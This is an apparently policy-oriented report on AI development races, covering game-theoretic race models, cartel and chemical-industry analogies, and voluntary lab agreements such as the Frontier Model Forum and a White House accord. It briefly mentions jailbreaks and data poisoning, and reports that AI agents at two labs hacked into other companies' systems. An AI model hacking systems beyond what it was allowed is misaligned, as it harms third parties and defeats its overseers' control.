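Companies can also vary in how careful they are, and some start ahead of others. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

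The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, describes this "enmity" as a number from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses its safety level based on what the second team could do. Say the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It values winning at about s − Δ and the leader's victory at s(1 − e), where e is enmity. Cutting safety is worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose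 full safety. If it rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Extra teams make this worse because they tend to shorten the lead. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams, a quarter with three and a seventh with six. The danger is greatest when risk-taking matters more than skill, since a lead in skill then offers less protection.

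Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. A team that knows exactly how close its rival is can tell how much safety to give up to win, while a team unsure of its own position or its rival's has less reason to make such a cut. On this view, publishing every lab's latest test scores could do harm by showing the labs how close the race is.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one, so nobody could plan around a known last round. Falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development. This fits the model fairly well, since the second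 team's willingness to cut safety forces the leader to do the same, although participants in an experiment have far less at stake than a company's board.

### Pacing as an equilibrium

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking firms that can adjust in this way could pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

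Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard (the rate at which a disaster occurs), and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

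Suppose both firms start at the threshold with a profit of 1 a year. They discount future profit at a rate of 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.06 and g is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the hazard is the same however far the firms go above the threshold.

If both firms pace, they advance at the threshold speed of 0.5, and their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 a year. A profit stream that starts at 1 is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate), so joint pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03) = 1/0.07, or about 14.3. If both race, their profits grow by 0.06 a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth 1/(0.04 + hazard). The two are equal at a hazard of 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance of disaster a year.

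At a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 16.7 and both firms prefer it, even though it carries an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. They prefer it because a disaster in the model costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier.

So far the comparison has been between two joint paths, and a firm controls only its own speed. To see what one firm would do, α and β need separate values, say 0.10 and 0.04. Take a hazard of 0.04, and suppose for a moment that each firm has to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever. The firm's own payoffs are then:

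| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Firm races | 16.7 | 12.5 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm gets more by racing, whatever its rival does. But firms can change speed, and if a rival sees the firm racing and immediately races too, the firm gets 12.5 instead of 16.7, which is less than the 14.3 it had from pacing. Cooperation can therefore last if firms can watch each other and respond.

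Fudenberg and Koh work out when each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy. Their main result concerns strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety. It divides the hazard into three ranges at (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which in the example are 0.03 and 0.05:

| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing from a tie at the threshold is not |
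| 0.03 to 0.05 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 0.05 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

In the middle range the firms are in a stag hunt again. Both would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gains a short period of safety and loses its lead. The upper limit depends on α alone, so the middle range can be very wide. If α were 1.00 and β 0.94, the difference between them would still be 0.06, but most of a firm's gain from advancing would be its rival's loss. Racing would then remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.50. Firms in such a market could race even though they knew that racing was extremely dangerous and that they both preferred to pace.

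Firms that intend to pace eventually may also lose the chance by waiting. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues during the pause. With the first set of values and a hazard of 0.04, a joint pause is worth more than racing only if it lasts about two years or less. Since the gap here grows as fast during racing as it closes during a pause, two years of racing would be enough to make a return to pacing unprofitable.

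Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower limit falls from 0.03 to 0.012, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Governments and charities that fund safety research could therefore help companies keep pacing, even if the companies never discuss it.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Pacing in this model depends on rivals noticing when a firm speeds up. AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders see mainly the released ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival believes both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up.

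Below the lower limit, pacing fails however short the delay, and at or above the upper limit it can survive any delay. Between the limits, it can survive delays up to a maximum length. With a hazard of 0.04, α of 0.10 and β of 0.04, the formula gives a maximum of about nine years, so secrecy would hardly matter. With α of 1.00 and β of 0.94, the maximum is about three and a half months. The second case is probably closer to the AI industry, where the leading groups sell similar products and customers can switch quickly. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured α or β for AI companies.

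An embedded evaluator could shorten or remove the delay. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracking a company's internal research and reporting its progress to others. A company might then rationally want an evaluator in its own building, because its promise to pace is more credible if rivals can see it pacing.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made a race more dangerous, but the two papers differ in what companies can do with the information. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team learns how close its rivals are and then makes one final choice, so it uses the knowledge to decide how much safety to cut. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond when it learns that its rival has stopped cooperating, and the threat of a response discourages the rival from stopping. Publishing capabilities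 is thus more likely to help companies that have already agreed on a pace than companies that are still racing. An evaluator could instead report only whether a company has kept to the agreed pace, which would reveal less about how close the companies are to one another.

### A calibrated race among three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled a race among three equal labs numerically. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period, and uses the rest to serve customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

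A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a prize worth half the industry's final value. Arriving a year before two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from a third to 55%. Gan assumes that at full speed, with half of all computing going to research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The length and the risk are important inputs, and both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

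The next table compares this race with a common limit, under which all three labs use the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint value.

| Each lab's computing spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring each lab to spend five times as much on safety lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, while a common limit lowers it by about 69. More safety work makes racing less dangerous, so the labs race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the safety requirement allows. Gan argues that, for the same reason, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

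Under a common limit, labs accept a month's delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, because they lose only a month's discounting. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points, which is why the labs race. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference. Another 7.5 points arise because a lab that delays might lose the prize. The prize matters less when the danger is lower. It explains 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common limit in the main case, but 44% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Both percentages are averages, because the prize's share depends on which cause Gan removes first.

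If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the common limit achieves. But the common limit nearly halts research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing, and stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. If the labs could accept a delay of no more than a year, the best common limit would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

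Gan's model assumes that labs are racing and that the danger at full speed is 75%, so it can't show that either is true. Gan then sets the pull of the prize so that labs in the model spend half their computing on research. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of pull reproduces that behaviour. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers typically estimate the risk at 5% to 10%, although the surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff. The model's comparison between policies is probably more useful than any single percentage.

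Gan also disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about voluntary pledges. In Gan's model, a promise to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab could gain by speeding up. But each lab sets its research share only once, so none can respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and their pledges can sometimes hold. Which model fits real labs better depends largely on how fast they would discover a breach.

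### How long cartels last

Economists have long studied cartels, in which competitors agree to restrict output or keep prices high. Each member is tempted to cheat because it could earn more by secretly selling extra. Most cartels are illegal, so members can't ask a court to enforce the deal and have to enforce it themselves.

In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of cartels across many industries and periods. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for a decade or more. So competitors can cooperate without a legal contract, but not reliably. Gan's common limit would have to hold for 69 months, longer than the average cartel lasted.

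Levenstein and Suslow found that new competitors and changing conditions were at least as much of a problem for cartels as secret cheating, which simple theory suggests should be the main reason they collapse. When demand shifted or one member grew faster than the rest, the members had to renegotiate their shares, and the cartel often broke down at that point. Cartels that lasted tended to have ways for members to monitor each other and adjust the deal.

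From 1992, the American company Archer Daniels Midland and four Asian producers fixed the price of lysine, an additive for animal feed, and later set sales quotas. They reported their sales to one another every month, and a member that had sold too much was expected to buy from those that had sold too little. The cartel ended in 1995, when the FBI, which had an informant inside Archer Daniels Midland, raided the company's offices. The monthly reports exposed cheating early, which is the role Fudenberg and Koh would give to an evaluator.

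The vitamin cartels of the 1990s show how outside producers can break an agreement. Roche and BASF belonged to several of these cartels, each covering a different vitamin. Those for vitamins A and E lasted about ten years, until competition authorities uncovered them. The vitamin C cartel collapsed in 1995, after about five years, because Chinese producers outside it had expanded and were selling for less. Continued advances by Chinese developers could similarly break an agreement among American AI groups, even if every member kept to it.

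In the formal models, the threat of racing forever keeps everyone cooperating. But *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a study of recent international cartels, found that those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, while those with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were less likely to. The theory may still hold, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and cartels that retaliate may already be in trouble. Still, the findings suggest that labs should decide in advance how to handle disputes and unequal losses instead of relying on the fear of an all-out race.

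Cartels are an imperfect guide to cooperation among AI labs. Researchers know mostly about cartels that authorities caught or that left records, so the average of five years may be too high or too low. Cartels also have to hide, whereas labs could pace openly and invite outside inspectors, where competition law allows it. But a cartel's members see the benefit in every quarter's profits, while the benefit of pacing is a disaster that doesn't happen. After a few quiet years, a board may wonder whether there was ever any danger. A firm that cheats on a cartel also gains some sales that the others can win back later, while a lab that cheats might gain a lasting lead.

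Industries that cooperate on safety are in some ways a closer parallel. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

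### What the models leave out

All three formal models assume that the companies agree on how dangerous racing is. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.01 values joint racing at 20 and joint pacing at 14.3, so it wants to race. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.06 values joint racing at only 10. So the two firms could fail to agree on a pace even if they trusted each other completely.

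Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a system is unsafe to build, and six groups each have an independent 90% chance of recognizing this. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest. If they compared their evidence before deciding, a group that was wrong might find out in time, so even talking, the lowest step on the ladder of cooperation, could be valuable.

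The models also treat companies as if they cared only about money. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption but call it a kind of worst case, since companies consist of people who mostly don't want to cause harm. They warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to be ruthless has a reason to be ruthless first. *Racing to the precipice* includes one other motive, enmity, but it makes restraint less likely. Two chief executives who despise each other may race even when both would earn more by slowing down.

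The models also simplify how safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it improves at a fixed rate whatever the companies do, and in Gan's it depends on time and on the computing that labs give it. But companies do much of their safety research on their newest models, so a pause could slow some of the work it was meant to allow. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this objection by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a lead and then use part of it for safety. They doubt that the winner would use it that way. The same doubt applies to a company, since it would have little lead to spare if a rival were close behind, and less need to race if its rivals were far behind.

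Finally, each model represents capability or research effort as a single number that everyone can in principle observe. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real agreements rarely make the difference between keeping a promise and breaking it so clear. If labs agreed to limit capability research, one could in good faith count a technique like reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety work while its rival considered it a breach. The rival would then have to decide whether to start racing.

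## Alliances and joint promises on research policy

Labs could avoid some of these disputes by writing down in advance what each must do and who decides whether it has done so. Four existing arrangements do part of this. The Partnership on AI is a broad coalition of companies, universities and charities. The Frontier Model Forum is a small industry body. At a summit in Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mainly concern published safety rules. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page promise about internal controls and audits.

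| | Partnership on AI (2016) | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 126 organisations in 16 countries (2024) | Six American companies (March 2025) | 20 companies from several countries | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia |
| What members must do | Support general principles | Take part in joint safety work; a 2025 agreement covers sharing information | Publish a safety framework; stop if they cannot keep severe risks within their own limits | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
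| Who checks | Nobody formally | Not public | No appointed body, but outsiders can read the frameworks | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee |
| What happens to a member that fails | No penalty in the principles | Not public | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |
| How one leaves | By resigning or not renewing | Not public | No stated procedure | No stated procedure |

### The Partnership on AI

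Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. In December 2025 its board included employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, alongside academics and campaigners. The Partnership mostly produces research and guidance, including a 2023 guide to releasing general-purpose models safely. Members help write this guidance but don't have to follow it.

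A coalition this broad suits subjects such as labelling AI-generated video, where broadcasters and civil liberties groups know things that labs don't. It is a poor place to discuss an unfixed security flaw, because more than a hundred organisations might hear about it.

Two members left the Partnership on AI in 2020. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, let its membership lapse while relations between the United States and China were worsening. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October. It said that the Partnership had not changed how member companies behaved or persuaded them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the companies were never likely to support, so its verdict isn't neutral. Baidu's exit did more damage to cooperation between developers because it broke a link between American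 and Chinese companies. Neither departure removed any protection the leading American labs had relied on, because the Partnership had never required them to provide any.

### How the Frontier Model Forum shares information

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Only developers of frontier models can join, and they must show a commitment to safety and take part in joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were the only members when they signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers were outside the Forum, so a warning sent to every member would not have reached them.

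Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which somebody tampers with the training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share the identity of a suspected attacker, the method of attack, or technical signs that an attack is under way.
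- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Labs have different reasons to share warnings about flaws and warnings about attackers. If Anthropic's staff find a wording that makes Claude explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same wording may well work on Gemini, because companies train their models in similar ways. Anthropic loses little by warning Google, which can then repair Gemini before anyone exploits the flaw. Anthropic also loses little by warning other labs about an attacker, who may target them next. Labs have reportedly also exchanged information on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

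Capabilities are harder to discuss because a lab that reports a dangerous new ability may reveal to competitors what its unreleased model can do. The formal models of AI races suggest that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous unless the companies have already agreed on a pace. The Forum's members have not, so they have a legitimate reason, as well as a selfish one, to be careful about sharing this information.

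The public description of the agreement gives little detail about members' obligations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the agreement exists "to facilitate information sharing", which could mean that members must report a serious flaw or only that they may. The description gives no deadline for reporting, no limits on how recipients may use the information, and no consequence for a member that does not report a flaw. It also doesn't explain how a member can withdraw or whether a departing member must protect information it has already received.

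The Forum has a good reason to keep individual warnings confidential, since attackers could use them, but that reason hardly applies to a reporting deadline. Without knowing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether members found no flaws in a quiet month or just didn't report them. Members may still be able to enforce the agreement informally by sharing less with a company that takes warnings and never gives any.

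The Forum's mandate also covers civil society and government, but only its member companies signed the 2025 agreement. Governments and independent researchers therefore depend on other channels to learn what the members have told each other.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The signatories include all six leading American groups, as well as Amazon, Nvidia and China's Zhipu. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign, though Alibaba and DeepSeek signed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

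Each Seoul signatory promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. If its safeguards could not keep a model below that level, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is stronger than any in the Accord because it includes a point at which a company must stop.

But each company chooses its own limit and judges whether its models have reached it. One lab might stop when a model could help a trained biologist make a weapon, and another only when a model could help a complete beginner make one. Both could keep their promises while releasing models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

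The signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This part of the promise is easy to check. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, which left a substantial minority of the signatories without one. xAI had released only a draft and published the finished version in August. The latecomers received some criticism but no penalty. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only leading labs that had published such a policy before Seoul, so the deadline probably prompted others to write one.

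### What the White House Accord requires

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg claimed that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment. This was not quite true, because Microsoft also trains its own models.

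The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
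2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The most important words in the text may be "operating as intended", the standard for both the internal team and the external auditor. An auditor applying it checks whether the controls work as the company designed them. A company that plans to review its agents' network activity once a week, and does so, passes. The auditor does not have to check whether a weekly review could stop an agent that breaks into another company's servers in an afternoon.

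Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing, so two auditors could approve two labs by quite different standards. Companies normally choose their own financial auditors too, but those auditors follow common accounting rules and a regulator can punish them.

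The board committee has a similar weakness, because Musk's 82% of the votes at SpaceX let him choose the directors who could serve on it. Such a committee could matter at a company whose directors can resist the chief executive.

The Accord's signatories did not promise to slow down, to stop training a model that fails an audit, or to tell one another about incidents. They also did not mention theft of model weights. The voluntary promises that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023 covered information sharing and the protection of unreleased weights. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that models have become much more powerful since then. The Accord goes further than the 2023 promises on governance because it gives the board a defined role.

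The companies signed together, but their promises do not depend on one another. If Meta never hired an auditor, OpenAI would still have to keep its own promise. The companies declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them. These are public promises, the third step on the ladder of cooperation, rather than a mutual agreement.

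The main joint promise is to meet regularly and set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Governments put more weight on shared responsibility in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement that doesn't oblige labs to do anything. In the declaration, which the Dutch government published on Government.nl in November, they said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

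Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Londono argues that the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a company that breaks its public promises. Such a case would be easiest to bring if a company claimed to have an external auditor but had none. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls, because the signatories did not define the word.

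### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that they agreed on deadlines for four central goals. The White House statement, in the passages quoted by CNA and in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), gives these dates:

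| Date | What the companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

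These dates make the Accord easier to check, since it will be clear on January 1 whether a company has an auditor. But the technical controls, which every other layer of the Accord depends on, have no completion date. By the end of December, the companies only have to announce when they expect to introduce them. The auditors could also start a month before the standards they are supposed to apply are ready.

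The White House statement on the boards is weaker than some reports suggest. According to the statement, the companies only aim for a meeting by the end of January, while IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) describes a commitment to set up independent committees by then. The article also reports that the companies and the government have not yet fully defined the "critical areas". The list includes cybersecurity and biosecurity, but a company could still dispute what else belongs on it.

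According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, these three signatories also want to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Three companies may agree on a demanding standard more easily than six. But Meta and SpaceXAI would have less reason to accept that standard as their own, and they may be the companies whose restraint the others most want.

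### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a promise of its own in its Charter of April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

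For this to happen, OpenAI would have to accept that a rival shared its values, took enough care, was ahead, and would more likely than not succeed within two years. The two sides are unlikely to agree on all of that. Suppose Anthropic put its chance of success at 60%. OpenAI, which can't see Anthropic's unreleased models, might say 40%. Anthropic could show OpenAI its results, but it would be giving away its lead before OpenAI had any duty to help. OpenAI could also reply that its own chances were just as good, so Anthropic was not ahead.

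OpenAI and Anthropic might not agree on what counts as AGI. A system that does most office work but can't repair a boiler could count as AGI under one reading of the definition but not another. Given how Anthropic's founders came to leave OpenAI, neither company is likely to vouch for the other's values.

An independent panel could solve part of the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, because some of their contractual rights depended on whether it had. A similar panel could examine two labs' internal results in confidence and decide which was ahead. Its task would be harder, though, because the Charter requires a forecast of success, while the contract required only judging an existing system.

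The clause remained in the Charter on OpenAI's website after the company's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI has never announced that a rival had met the condition. No other lab is a party to the Charter, so none could easily demand that OpenAI honor the clause, and OpenAI can rewrite it. The OpenAI Foundation would probably have to force the decision, which would mean asking a company with investors and very large computing contracts to give up its main business because of a disputed forecast. The clause may still have some value as a record of what OpenAI once thought a responsible company should do, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

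### Lessons from the chemical industry

Economists and management researchers have studied industries that regulate themselves without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry lost public trust. The industry's American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Member companies had to follow codes of practice for pollution, plant safety and other matters, but they assessed their own progress, and the association had no formal sanctions for those that fell short.

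King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government every year, whether or not their owners belong to the association. The reports gave King and Lenox data on roughly 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They could then see which firms were dirtier than their peers and how quickly each firm improved.

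Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme started, members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme attracts companies that want a good reputation without doing the work.

Members of an industry association are tempted to let others pay for precautions that benefit them all. Suppose a precaution costs one company $10 million and improves the whole industry's reputation by an amount worth $30 million, shared equally among 150 members. The company gets back only $200,000, so each member would rather let the others pay.

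There are fairly good reasons to expect the same of AI alliances. The Seoul signatories set their own limits, the Accord's signatories hire their own auditors, and neither group faces a stated penalty. A lab that has just had an embarrassing incident may gain the most from signing a safety pledge, as the dirtier chemical firms did from joining Responsible Care.

But there are only a few leading AI groups. With six members instead of 150, the company in the example gets back $5 million of its $10 million, so the precaution needs much less additional benefit to be worthwhile. Journalists and former employees also watch each lab closely, and the public is more likely to blame OpenAI for an OpenAI accident than to blame the whole industry. And since nearly all the leading American labs signed the Accord, the signatories can't be only those with something to hide.

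How well an industry regulates itself also seems to depend on the kind of harm. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. In a separate study, the same researchers estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own property and stops production, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, AI alliances may be better at preventing stolen weights and runaway agents, which hurt the developer directly, than at preventing models from helping strangers make weapons.

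King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required the same reports from members and non-members. AI has no comparable long-running record, although one may be starting. Crowell & Moring report that several states now have laws on reporting critical incidents. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that met the companies in December, has asked the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, to set up incident-reporting mechanisms. If those reports cover every developer on the same terms and the government publishes them, researchers could begin to compare the Accord's signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign.

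## Shared security norms and how they spread or erode

Labs follow many safety practices without any agreement to do so, because a rival follows them or because their staff and customers expect it. These practices can spread quickly because nobody has to negotiate them, but a lab can also drop one without breaking a promise.

### Which practices the labs share

The leading labs all protect their model weights, but they have not agreed on how secure the weights should be. The closest thing to a shared measure is the research institute RAND's five-level security scale, on which level 4 is designed to stop most routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly this level for the whole industry once AI can greatly accelerate AI research. For that stage, Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects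 and much fuller logging of its internal work, but it doesn't promise to reach level 4.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists three thefts of secrets from AI companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of how it builds its models. In January 2026 a court convicted the former Google employee Linwei Ding of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading labs. The Mercor theft shows that a supplier's weak security can expose several labs at once, however well each protects its own systems.

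The labs exchange threat information under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting in May. The best-documented use of the agreement concerns distillation.

Labs commonly test models before release, but they don't share a set of tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests every frontier model before release, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company promises outside testing only where it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate that companies still share information about AI progress when and how they find convenient.

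Danger thresholds have spread further, and some are now very similar. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that could help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's first threshold covers almost the same person and the same weapons. The two companies' thresholds for AI that improves AI differ more. Anthropic's is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is either a superhuman research agent or progress at about five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI says it will halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic makes no comparable unconditional promise.

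Withholding hazardous findings is the least settled of these practices. Both companies reserve the right to redact their safety reports, and OpenAI gives protecting intellectual property and protecting safety as reasons in the same sentence, so outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given redaction. Toner argues that protecting intellectual property rarely conflicts with protecting safety, because governments mostly need test results, the goals that companies train into models, and evidence of how far AI is automating research, and little of this overlaps with trade secrets. She warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold this information. The norm exists mostly in words, since the labs have no common rule about what is too dangerous to publish.

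### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

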